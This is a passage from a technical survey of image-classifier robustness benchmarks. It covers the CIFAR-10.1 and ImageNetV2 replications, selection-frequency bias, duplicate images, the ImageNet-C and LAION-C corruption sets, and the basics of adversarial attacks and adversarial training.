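Recht and colleagues then chose ten images per class so that the acceptance rates matched those of the original images. They checked all 10,000 by hand and replaced rejects over 33 rounds. In one round they noticed that about half of the new great white shark images showed museum models or statues, and replaced some of them with images of live sharks. Some wrong labels remained, judging by the later estimate from Volkov and colleagues. Recht and colleagues did not measure any classifier's accuracy on either set until they had finalized the images.

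### The drops and the linear relation

Every classifier did worse on the new images. The table shows a selection, all from 2019 or earlier.

| Dataset | Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
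| CIFAR-10 | Random features (an older method) | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet-Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Sampling error cannot explain drops this large. The standard error is about 0.7 points on CIFAR-10.1 at 90% accuracy and 0.5 points on ImageNetV2 at 70%. The best ImageNet network's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, close to that of the 2013 contest winner. Recht and colleagues equated this drop with the loss of about five years of progress.

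The order of the classifiers hardly changed. None of the 34 on CIFAR-10 moved by more than four places, and a straight line predicts the new accuracy well from the old:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

By the first formula, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 93% accuracy on the original test set should get 84.5% on the new one, and a classifier with 97% should get 91.2%. The gap between them grows from 4 points to almost 7.

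### Why preserved rankings count against overfitting

The drop from the original test set to the new one has three possible parts:

drop = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error.

The adaptivity gap is the amount by which tuning on the original test images has inflated the score. The distribution gap comes from any systematic difference between the old and new images. It is impossible to tell the two apart from a single network, but comparing networks from different years gives some evidence. Later networks come from more rounds of tuning on the same images. If tuning explained their higher scores, they should lose the most on new images, and the line should flatten towards the top. Instead, the slopes are above 1, and the newest networks lost the fewest points.

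The slope overstates the case somewhat, because accuracy cannot exceed 100% and strong networks have fewer points to lose. Recht and colleagues found that their results fit a line better on the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy a by Φ⁻¹(a), the point on a standard bell curve with a share a of the area to its left. They offer a simple model that would produce such a line. Each image has a difficulty τ, drawn from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and a network with skill s classifies it correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). The network's accuracy on the whole set is then

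Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, μ rises, σ stays the same, and every network's accuracy drops by the same amount on the probit scale. The published accuracies come close to this pattern. On CIFAR-10 the drop is 0.45 for the best network and 0.50 for the weakest classifier. On ImageNet it is 0.36 for PNASNet-Large and 0.31 for AlexNet. On this scale, the later networks kept their lead on the new images, though they barely extended it on CIFAR-10 and may have lost a little of it on ImageNet. That is still hard to reconcile with the idea that years of tuning produced most of the gains.

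A uniform loss is harder to rule out because, as Recht and colleagues concede, the ranking would stay intact if tuning had inflated every network's score by the same amount. Their cross-validation results make this unlikely, though. They retrained a VGG network five times, each time replacing a different fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images with the original test images. The network scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the held-out training images, against 93.6% on the original test set and 84.9% on the new one. Results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet were similar, with top-5 accuracies of about 92.6% on five held-out parts, 92.5% on the validation set and 84.7% on ImageNetV2. Researchers had not selected networks by their accuracy on these held-out images, although they do use the training images when adjusting training settings. Retuning a VGG network's training settings for CIFAR-10.1 also recovered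 only half a percentage point.

It is less clear why so much reuse did so little damage. One suggestion is that researchers only build on clear improvements, which limits how much they can learn about individual test images. Another is that the networks are too similar for selection to pick out ones that scored well by chance. The example of 100 networks assumed independent errors, but the CIFAR-10 networks tended to fail on the same images.

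### Selection frequency and the choice of cut-off

With overfitting an unlikely cause, Recht and colleagues looked for differences between the images. The share of workers who accept an image for its class is its selection frequency. An image that nine out of ten workers accept as a throne has a selection frequency of 0.9. Low values usually mean that the object is hard to recognise or the label is doubtful. From the same pool of Flickr candidates, Recht and colleagues put together three versions of ImageNetV2 with different rules:

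| Version | Rule for choosing ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Same spread of frequencies as the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Threshold0.7 | Any images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| TopImages | The ten images with the highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The difference between the strictest and the loosest rule is about 14 points, roughly the range covered by all the tested convolutional networks that were better than AlexNet. All three versions went through the same manual review. "ImageNetV2 accuracy" normally refers to MatchedFrequency, so a much higher score in a paper may come from another version.

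The original validation images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same experiment, slightly below that of MatchedFrequency. By this measure, the new images were no harder for people to recognise than the old ones, yet the networks' accuracy was almost 12 percentage points lower on them.

### Noise in the selection frequencies

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argue that the match was only apparent. In their analogy, someone has a pile of coins that always land heads and a pile of fair coins, flips every coin ten times, and keeps only the fair coins that land heads all ten times (about one in 1,024). The two groups now have identical records, but the fair coins are still fair, and only further flips can reveal this.

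Ten workers give an equally noisy reading of an image. Suppose eight of them accept it. If the image comes from the raw Flickr results, where unsuitable pictures are common, its true selection frequency is probably below 0.8 and the workers were generous by chance. A validation image has already passed ImageNet's original filter, so its true frequency is likely to be higher. In symbols, if s is the true frequency and ŝ the measured one, then

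p(s | ŝ) is proportional to p(ŝ | s) × p(s),

and p(s), the spread of true frequencies in the source, differs between Flickr and ImageNet. Matching images on ŝ therefore does not match them on s.

A simplified model shows how large the effect can be. Let the true frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution on Flickr and a Beta(α+1, β) distribution in ImageNet, and let n workers judge each image. The matched set then has the distribution

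n/(n+α+β) × ImageNet + (α+β)/(n+α+β) × Flickr.

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, the set behaves like a mixture of 71% ImageNet and 29% unfiltered Flickr. Its true average frequency is 0.57 instead of 0.60, even though the measured frequencies match exactly. More workers reduce the Flickr share, but no finite number removes it.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 new workers judge each image, with original and ImageNetV2 images mixed in the same grids. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so the order had reversed. Both figures are higher than in the first experiment, probably because only workers with a good record could take part and they were paid more. The workers could not tell which set an image came from, so these changes should have affected both sets alike.

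To estimate how much of the accuracy drop this explains, they reweighted the ImageNetV2 images to match the frequencies of the original images. With the 40 workers' raw results, the average drop shrank from 11.7 points to 5.7. Results from 40 workers still contain some noise, so they corrected for it in two ways. The jackknife, a standard method that estimates bias by leaving out one worker at a time, gave 4.6 points. Fitting a smooth distribution of true frequencies gave 3.6 ± 1.5 points, which is their main result. The slope of the line between old and new accuracy fell from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09, so the extra advantage of later networks also disappeared.

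The direction of this bias is well supported, because it also appears in the data from the first experiment. When Engstrom and colleagues redid the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 points to 14. Removing poor candidates from the pool before matching raised accuracy on the matched set by about 3 points, at almost the same measured frequency.

The size of the correction is less certain, because the first experiment had too few workers per image to confirm it and the model does not account for some workers accepting more images than others. Engstrom and colleagues expect that accounting for this would explain more of the gap. They also point out that two groups of workers, years apart, accepted the original images and may have understood the task differently, while only one group has accepted the new images.

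*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) describes the same problem in remeasuring ImageNet's own images. Every image had already passed a filter, so a low reading is more likely to be an underestimate. The paper also found that classes with higher selection frequencies are usually, but not always, easier for a ResNet-50, so equal frequencies do not guarantee equal difficulty.

Both groups attribute the drop mainly to harder images. They disagree on whether people also find these images harder. According to the second measurement, people find the ImageNetV2 images slightly harder. The remaining 3.6 points reflect any overfitting and all other differences between the sets. None of this explains the drop on CIFAR-10.1, because Recht and colleagues didn't use selection frequencies to build it.

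### Near-duplicates in CIFAR and the ciFAIR test sets

Some CIFAR test images are near-copies of training images, so a network can classify them from memory. Recht and colleagues found about 800 near-copies in the CIFAR-10 test set, or 8%, and most classifiers got 99 to 100% of these right. If a network with 93% overall accuracy gets all of them right, its accuracy on the other 92% of images is (0.93 − 0.08)/0.92, or 92.4%. Near-copies therefore explain only 0.6 points of the drop of more than 8 points on the rebuilt test set.

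Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, searched CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for test images that duplicate training images. They trained a small network on the training images and used its internal features to find the most similar training image for each test image. One person then inspected the pairs, starting with the most similar, and stopped after 20 unrelated pairs in a row. Besides exact copies, they counted as duplicates any versions of the same shot with different colours, cropping or scale, and different pictures that a viewer can only tell apart at second glance.

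| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Test images with a duplicate in the training set | 286 | 891 |
| Duplicates within the test set | 39 | 104 |
| Total share of the test set | 3.25% | 10% |
| Average error on the original test set | 4.35% | 21.15% |
| Average error on the ciFAIR test set | 4.77% | 23.88% |

Barz and Denzler's count for CIFAR-10 is less than half of Recht and colleagues', probably in part because they checked only one nearest neighbour per image, while Recht and colleagues checked ten under each of two similarity measures. Definitions also differ between studies. *Datamodels* (2022), which also searched CIFAR for leaked test images, asked crowd workers to pick out pictures of exactly the same object, a slightly different criterion from Barz and Denzler's. Barz and Denzler suspected that the Toronto group skipped its duplicate check for CIFAR-100, because CIFAR-100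 has some exact copies and CIFAR-10 has none.

Barz and Denzler replaced all the duplicates with new pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images and called the results ciFAIR-10 and ciFAIR-100. The training sets stayed the same. Across six networks, the error rate rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The 9% to 14% drop in accuracy given in the paper's abstract is the relative increase in error, not a change in percentage points. The ranking changed only on CIFAR-10, where two networks that had been separated by a single test image swapped places.

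Memorised duplicates account for only part of this increase on CIFAR-10. ResNet-110 made no errors on the test images with a duplicate in the training set, and its error on the whole test set was 5.26%, so its error on the remaining images was about 5.4%. If the replacements had been as hard as those remaining images, its ciFAIR-10 error would also have been about 5.4%. It was 5.77%, which means at least 51 errors on at most 325 replacements, or roughly 16%. By the same calculation, duplicates account for most of the increase on CIFAR-100.

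That 16% is close to the 14.8% error of ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10.1. Two groups independently selected new images from the same source, following the same instructions, and ResNet-110 got their images wrong two to three times as often as the originals. Perhaps the Toronto students had already taken the clearest images, or applied the instructions more strictly than the written version suggests. This is difficult to test because 80 Million Tiny Images is no longer available.

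### How little people notice the difference

For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues checked whether the new images are harder for people too. Nine graduate students labelled the roughly 5% of images in each set that the most classifiers had misclassified, in random order and without knowing which set an image came from. On average, they scored 0.8 points higher on the new images. The experiment was small, with only 115 new images, but it showed no sign of the drop in accuracy seen in the classifiers. Networks trained to tell the two sets apart were right at most 53.1% of the time, which is within the range of chance, though they had only 3,200 images to learn from. On ImageNet there is a slight but visible difference, with about 85 out of 100 workers approving an average original image and 81 approving an average image from ImageNetV2.

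A network's accuracy can thus fall by several percentage points, or by more than ten, merely because someone else collected the photographs. This complicates every robustness test that uses new images, since part of any drop may come from the new collection rather than the unusual viewpoint or style under study. Researchers allow for this by measuring effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on a shifted test set exceeds what its clean accuracy would predict for an ordinary model. None of the 30 classifiers in the first CIFAR-10.1 study clearly exceeded its predicted accuracy. Recht and colleagues later added a network trained to withstand adversarial perturbations, and it fell almost exactly on the line that relates the other models' clean accuracy to their accuracy on the new test set.

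## Common corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C

New photographs differ from the old ones in uncontrolled ways, so it is hard to tell why accuracy drops on them. Altering the original photographs avoids this problem. If a program blurs a validation image, the object and the label stay the same, so only the blur can explain why a network that was right before is now wrong. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, which contain degraded copies of the ImageNet validation images and the CIFAR-10 test images. The degradations, called common corruptions, imitate the effects of cameras, weather and file compression.

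### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light), impulse noise (stray pixels, as from bit errors) |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom (as when a camera moves quickly towards an object) |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion (stretching or shrinking small regions), pixelation, JPEG compression |

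Each corruption has five severities, from barely noticeable to severe enough to make the image nearly unrecognisable. With 15 corruptions, ImageNet-C has 75 versions of 50,000 images, or 3.75 million in all. Some corruptions also vary from image to image; the fog pattern, for example, is different in each one. The large total makes scores look more precise than they are, because the images all come from the same 50,000 photographs.

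Hendrycks and Dietterich intend these corruptions to be new to a network when it is tested, so they ask researchers not to train on them, and to say so if they do. They allow any other training images and any other distortions, such as uniform noise. They restrict training because people cope with a new photo filter without practice, while earlier studies had found that a network trained on one kind of blur does not learn to handle other kinds. A network trained on the test corruptions would therefore look more robust than it is. For tuning, they supply one extra corruption per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

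The 2019 paper that introduced ImageNet-C does not mention a CIFAR-100 version, but *AugMix* reported results on CIFAR-100-C by the end of that year.

### Corruption error and its mean

Fog usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet. Let E(s, c) be the share of images that a network gets wrong under corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is

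CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [the same sum for AlexNet],

usually written as a percentage. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

A network can have a low mCE simply because it makes few errors on any images. The relative version therefore subtracts the error on clean images first:

relative CE(c) = [sum of (E(s, c) − clean error)] / [the same sum for AlexNet].

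With Gaussian noise, averaged over the five severities, AlexNet misclassifies 88.6% of images and ResNet-50 about 70.9%. ResNet-50's corruption error is therefore 70.9/88.6, or 80%. On clean images the two networks have error rates of 43.5% and 23.9%, so ResNet-50's relative corruption error is (70.9 − 23.9)/(88.6 − 43.5) = 47.0/45.1, or 104%. ResNet-50 makes fewer errors than AlexNet on noisy images, but noise raises its error rate slightly more.

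Dividing by AlexNet's errors also gives the corruptions unequal weight. AlexNet's average error is 56.5% for brightness and 92.3% for impulse noise, so one percentage point of error on brightness changes the mCE 1.6 times as much as one point on impulse noise. If network A's error is 10 points lower than network B's on brightness, 12 points higher on impulse noise, and the same on every other corruption, A has the higher average error but the lower mCE.

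On the CIFAR versions, most papers skip this division and report the plain average error or accuracy over all corruptions and severities. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) is an exception. It computes an mCE for CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C by dividing by the errors of a ResNet-18, and it averages over 19 corruptions, including the four extra ones. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) uses an mCE with 49 corruption types for models that answer questions about images. Two mCE values are comparable only if they use the same reference network and the same corruptions.

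### From AlexNet to ResNet and beyond

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested networks trained only on clean ImageNet images:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4 | 84.6 |
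| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

The mCE fell steadily from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but the relative mCE did not. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the lower mCE came mostly from higher overall accuracy, and that robustness to corruption had barely changed.

This result could be an artefact of subtracting percentages, since AlexNet has less accuracy to lose, but it also holds on the probit scale, which best fitted the results on the rebuilt test sets. In the published figures, averaged over all corruptions, AlexNet's accuracy falls from 56.5% to 21.1% and ResNet-50's from 76.1% to about 39.0%. On the probit scale, these drops are 0.97 for AlexNet and 0.99 for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 looks more robust only when the drop is measured as a share of clean accuracy, of which it keeps 51% and AlexNet 37%.

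This did not hold for long, as DenseNet-161 and ResNeXt-101 already had a lower relative mCE than AlexNet in the same paper. *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust networks by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, gives later results as plain accuracy for all three corrupted sets. The table shows accuracy on the corrupted images, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Test set | Ordinary network | AugMix (ResNeXt on CIFAR, ResNet-50 on ImageNet) | Best entry |
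|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 73.5% (94.8%) | 89.1% (95.8%) | 92.8% (96.6%) |
| CIFAR-100-C | – | 65.1% (78.9%) | 71.1% (79.9%) |
| ImageNet-C | 39.5% (76.7%) | 49.3% (77.3%) | 67.6% (81.4%) |

The best ImageNet-C entry is a version of DeiT, a transformer, which is a newer design than the convolutional networks above. Its drop on the probit scale is 0.44, less than half that of an ordinary ResNet-50, so this is a real gain in robustness on these 15 corruptions. But the corruption rankings have no entries from after 2022 and no longer show the state of the art. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a network trained without labels and reports the best ImageNet-C results among the models it compares.

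Small preprocessing choices can also affect a ranking. ImageNet-C images are already 224×224 pixels, but RobustBench at first enlarged them to 256×256 and cropped them again. When Croce and colleagues removed this step in May 2022, the top two entries swapped places.

### ImageNet-P and unstable predictions

Hendrycks and Dietterich also built ImageNet-P, which tests whether a network's prediction stays the same while an image changes slightly. Each validation image becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames showing one of ten gradual changes, such as sliding sideways one pixel at a time, tilting a little or slowly getting brighter. The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frame pairs on which the network's top prediction differs. For the noise sequences, each noisy frame is compared with the clean one instead. Dividing a network's flip probability by AlexNet's gives its flip rate,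 and averaging over the ten changes gives the mean flip rate.

When an object gradually changed size, ResNet-18's prediction changed between 15.6% of neighbouring frames, or more than four times in 30 steps. The mean flip rate was 58.0% for ResNet-50 and 43.2% for ResNeXt-101. VGG-19 has a worse mCE than ResNet-18 but a better flip rate (66.9% against 72.8%), so stability and corruption robustness do not always go together. The flip rate also does not measure accuracy, and a network that labelled every image a cat would have a flip rate of zero.

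### Training augmentations that resemble the test

Most of the early gains on ImageNet-C came from data augmentation, or training on randomly altered copies of the images. One such method, AugMix, chains several simple alterations such as rotations and colour changes, blends the results, and trains the network to give similar predictions for the different versions. It lowered the average error of a ResNeXt on CIFAR-10-C by 16.6 percentage points. Researchers using such methods leave out any alteration that is also a test corruption.

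Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, argue that it is not enough to leave out training augmentations that exactly match the test corruptions. For example, overlaying several shifted copies of a picture gives a result that looks like motion blur. In their first experiment, networks trained on images made by overlaying geometrically altered copies did much better on motion-blurred CIFAR-10 images than a network trained on clean images, although none had trained on motion blur. Training on overlaid copies with altered colours did not help.

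To measure this kind of resemblance, they ran 100 images through a trained network before and after an alteration t and averaged the change in its last hidden layer. Call this average f(t). The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption c is then

distance = minimum over sampled alterations a of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖.

Mintun and colleagues measure the distance to the closest sample because a network needs few relevant examples. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. They also compared 512 augmentation methods, made from all subsets of nine simple alterations. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, but not for brightness.

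To test this directly, they wrote 30 new corruptions and picked the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, while keeping an ordinary network's average error about the same as on ImageNet-C. They fixed the selection method before they looked at the augmentation methods' results. The new set, ImageNet-C-bar, includes checkerboards, sparkles and ripples. The table gives the reduction in error compared with an ordinary ResNet-50, calculated from their results.

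| Training method | Gain on ImageNet-C (points) | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar (points) | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment (alterations chosen for clean accuracy) | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet (images repainted in other styles) | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
| ANT (noise learned by a second network) | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
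| DeepAugment (changes made inside an image-processing network) | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix performed equally well on ImageNet-C, but only AugMix kept most of its gain on a new set of corruptions. On CIFAR-10, AugMix's gain fell from 15.9 points to 11.1 with the new corruptions, and Patch Gaussian's fell from 10.0 to 3.3. Five networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation did not consistently do worse on the new set, and some did better, so the new corruptions are not simply harder.

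The remaining gains also depend on a few corruptions. Without the checkerboard and one type of noise, Patch Gaussian's error on ImageNet-C-bar was 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for the ordinary network, while AugMix was still about three points better. Broad augmentation therefore seems to bring some general robustness, but only about half as much as ImageNet-C scores imply. Mintun and colleagues recommend holding back some dissimilar corruptions as a final test, just as researchers hold back images. The four extra corruptions from 2019 are too similar to the original 15 to serve this purpose.

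Hendrycks and other colleagues had defended the benchmark in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020). They collected photographs with real blur and found that the network with the best ImageNet-C result, trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, also had the lowest error on these photographs. This is good evidence that gains on ImageNet-C carry over to real blur, which looks like the computed version. It is consistent with the results on sparkles and checkerboards, since Mintun and colleagues also expect gains to carry over between similar corruptions.

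### Blur and compression in web-scale training data

Researchers can be sure they have followed the rule against training on the test corruptions only if they know what is in their training data, and nobody knows this for a web-scale model. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms. They easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and compression artefacts. A network trained on such data may therefore score well on ImageNet-C because it was trained on similar corruptions, and its score may be a poor guide to its robustness to new ones.

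Li and colleagues' other evidence is weaker. They used a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, based on a CLIP network's internal features, and got about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and their own new set. A higher value means that the two sets' features differ more, but heavy distortion will raise it whether or not training included similar distortions. They also point out that models find the new set harder, but this is partly because they set the highest intensities so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer would do no better than guessing.

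None of this measures how much of a web-scale model's score comes from exposure to the corrupted images, which would require training the same network with and without them. A small result in *SwordBench* (2026) is at least consistent with the idea that many of the corruptions no longer lower accuracy much. In a test with only two kinds of object, only Gaussian noise and shot noise consistently lowered accuracy across several networks. The test left out severity 5, which often hides the object.

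### LAION-C

Li and colleagues designed six distortions that are unlikely to occur even in web-scale data:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with another small picture of a similar colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the image sideways, displaces the colour channels and adds horizontal lines.
- Vertical Lines redraws the image as short, bent line segments.
- Geometric Shapes covers the image with 150 to 1,000 overlapping circles, squares and stars.
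- Stickers pastes in 100 to 1,200 small patches from other ImageNet pictures.
- Luminance Checkerboard lightens and darkens alternate squares of a 14×14 grid.

Each distortion has five intensities. At the highest, the stickers and shapes cover more than 90% of the object. People cannot choose among 1,000 classes in a few seconds, so Li and colleagues merged some ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and tool. They picked 273 validation images for each and removed ambiguous pictures by hand. This gives 4,368 photographs and 131,040 distorted images. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

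Because the distortions are so severe, the images might no longer contain enough information. Li and colleagues checked this by training a large vision transformer on more than 336,000 distorted images. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic and from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines, so enough information is left for most of the test. On clean images sorted into the same 16 classes, it had scored 99.8% before this training. (The paper gives conflicting figures for Geometric Shapes and Stickers.)

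They tested 58 vision models and, on a subset of the images, two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A standard ResNet-50 scored 19.9% and the best model, a giant transformer called EVA, scored 67.5%. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 50.2%. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, so about one pair of models in six changes order between them.

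Training on web-scale data does not guarantee a high score. A mid-sized vision transformer trained on 2 billion LAION images scored 36.4%, while one trained on the larger version of ImageNet scored 47.1%. The second model also divides images into smaller patches, which may explain some of its lead.

### Models against human observers

For comparison, 19 students classified distorted images in a darkened room at the University of Tübingen, using a chin rest. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They first practised on clean images and other distortions, and they earned a bonus for good results. Each student judged 600 images, for a total of 11,400 answers.

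| Distortion | Best model | Best observer | Average observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Glitched | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Vertical Lines | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Geometric Shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| All six | 67.5% | 55.2% | 47.0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers, whereas a few years earlier people were far ahead. The results largely support this. The best observer still leads on Mosaic, but the lead is inconclusive because each student observer judged only about 300 images per distortion, which gives a standard error of nearly three points. The models' advantage on the last three distortions is far too large to be due to chance.

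The 55.2% for the best observer is an average of the best scores on each of the six distortions. Each student saw only two distortions, so these scores come from different groups of about six people, while the 67.5% comes from a single model. The time limit on viewing each image may have lowered the students' scores.

Beating people on this test does not mean seeing as people do. Li and colleagues compared which images people and models got wrong, using

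κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

where two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 60% of the time, chance alone makes them agree on 52% of images, and an observed agreement of 70% gives a κ of 0.375. Between people and models, κ stayed below about 0.45. Li and colleagues suspect that models sometimes use the bits of background still visible between the stickers. That would be a useful skill for this test, but a risky one where backgrounds are misleading.

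The strongest models do well on distortions they have probably never seen, so exposure to blur and compression cannot fully explain their robustness.

### What a fixed list of corruptions is still good for

Engineers use regression tests to check that a change to a system has not broken something that used to work. A corruption benchmark can serve as one even if the network was trained on blur, because users will notice if a new version of a product's classifier gets 10 points worse on blurred images. The list of corruptions is fixed and public, so results stay comparable from one version to the next. It makes sense to look at each corruption separately, since the average can stay the same even when the classifier gets much worse on fog.

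The list of corruptions should then match the conditions in which the system will work. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents DeepBench, a tool that tests models on corruptions chosen for a specialised field and lets users add their own. Developers in such a field may have good reason to train on the corruptions they expect, although the ImageNet-C rules discourage this. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes a related objection, that ImageNet-C underestimates robustness in many applications because it treats every corruption as unexpected. For example, a dirty camera lens produces the same blur all day, so a system can adapt to it.

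ImageNet-C also remains informative for networks trained only on ImageNet, since researchers can inspect the training images and augmentations. Even these networks have seen some compression artifacts in training, because ImageNet pictures are JPEG files and JPEG compression is one of the ImageNet-C corruptions. The results of Mintun and colleagues apply fully to these networks, so a new augmentation method needs testing on corruptions unlike those it was built around. For example, *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports results for networks trained on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-C, the ten corruptions from Mintun and colleagues, twelve corruptions that use the three-dimensional layout of a scene, and corrupted copies of ImageNetV2.

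## Adversarial attacks and the RobustBench ranking

Adversarial attacks, unlike the corruptions in ImageNet-C, target a particular network. They can ruin an ordinary network's accuracy even when the changes to a photograph are too small for people to notice. An undefended Wide ResNet in the RobustBench ranking correctly classifies 94.78% of the CIFAR-10 test images, but 0.0% when an attacker can alter them.

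### The limit on pixel changes

The usual test on the CIFAR sets lets an attacker move each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range, or 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The limit on ImageNet is 4/255. If δ is the list of changes and ε the limit, the rule is

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δ_i| ≤ ε.

An attack may change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image at once. A second ranking for CIFAR-10 limits the total size of the change, rather than the change to each value, to √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …) ≤ 0.5, where each δ is the change to one value and values run from 0 to 1. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a total of 1.74, which exceeds this limit, but an attack can change a few pixels by much more than 8/255.

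Croce and colleagues, who run RobustBench, assume that the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed change. Nobody can test every change, because even if pixel values move only in whole steps, most have 17 possible settings, and the number of possible versions of one CIFAR image has about 3,780 digits. Researchers therefore run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that the network misclassifies an allowed version of the image, but an attack may fail only because it is too weak, so every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value.

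Some methods instead prove that no allowed change to an image can make the network misclassify it, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. For one small network on the CIFAR-10 ranking, the lower bound is 32.24%, close to the upper bound of 32.64% found by attacks. But the network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%, and for most networks the lower bound is far too low to be useful.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

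Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write attack and defence as one problem. Let f_θ be a network with weights θ, and let L be its loss on an image x with label y, which is high when the labelled class gets little probability. The aim is

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

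The attacker solves the inner maximization by choosing the change to the image that raises the loss most, and the defender solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss low.

The standard method for the inner part is projected gradient descent. It starts from a random allowed change and repeats the step

δ_new = clip(δ_old + α × sign(g), −ε, +ε),

where g is the gradient, which gives for each pixel value the direction that increases the loss. Suppose a pixel value currently has a change of +5, the step size α is 2, and a higher value would increase the loss. The first step takes the change to +7. The second would take it to +9, so the method cuts it back to +8. All the other values move at the same time, and the pixel itself must also stay between 0 and 255.

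Adversarial training runs such an attack on the training images during training and adjusts the network's weights to classify the altered images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues use ten attack steps of 2/255 each. A training step then takes about nine times as much computation as usual, because the network has to process every image again for each step of the attack. They also use a loss called TRADES, which penalises differences between the network's outputs for the clean and the attacked image. A coefficient β sets the strength of this penalty, which determines the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

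### Why early defences were overrated

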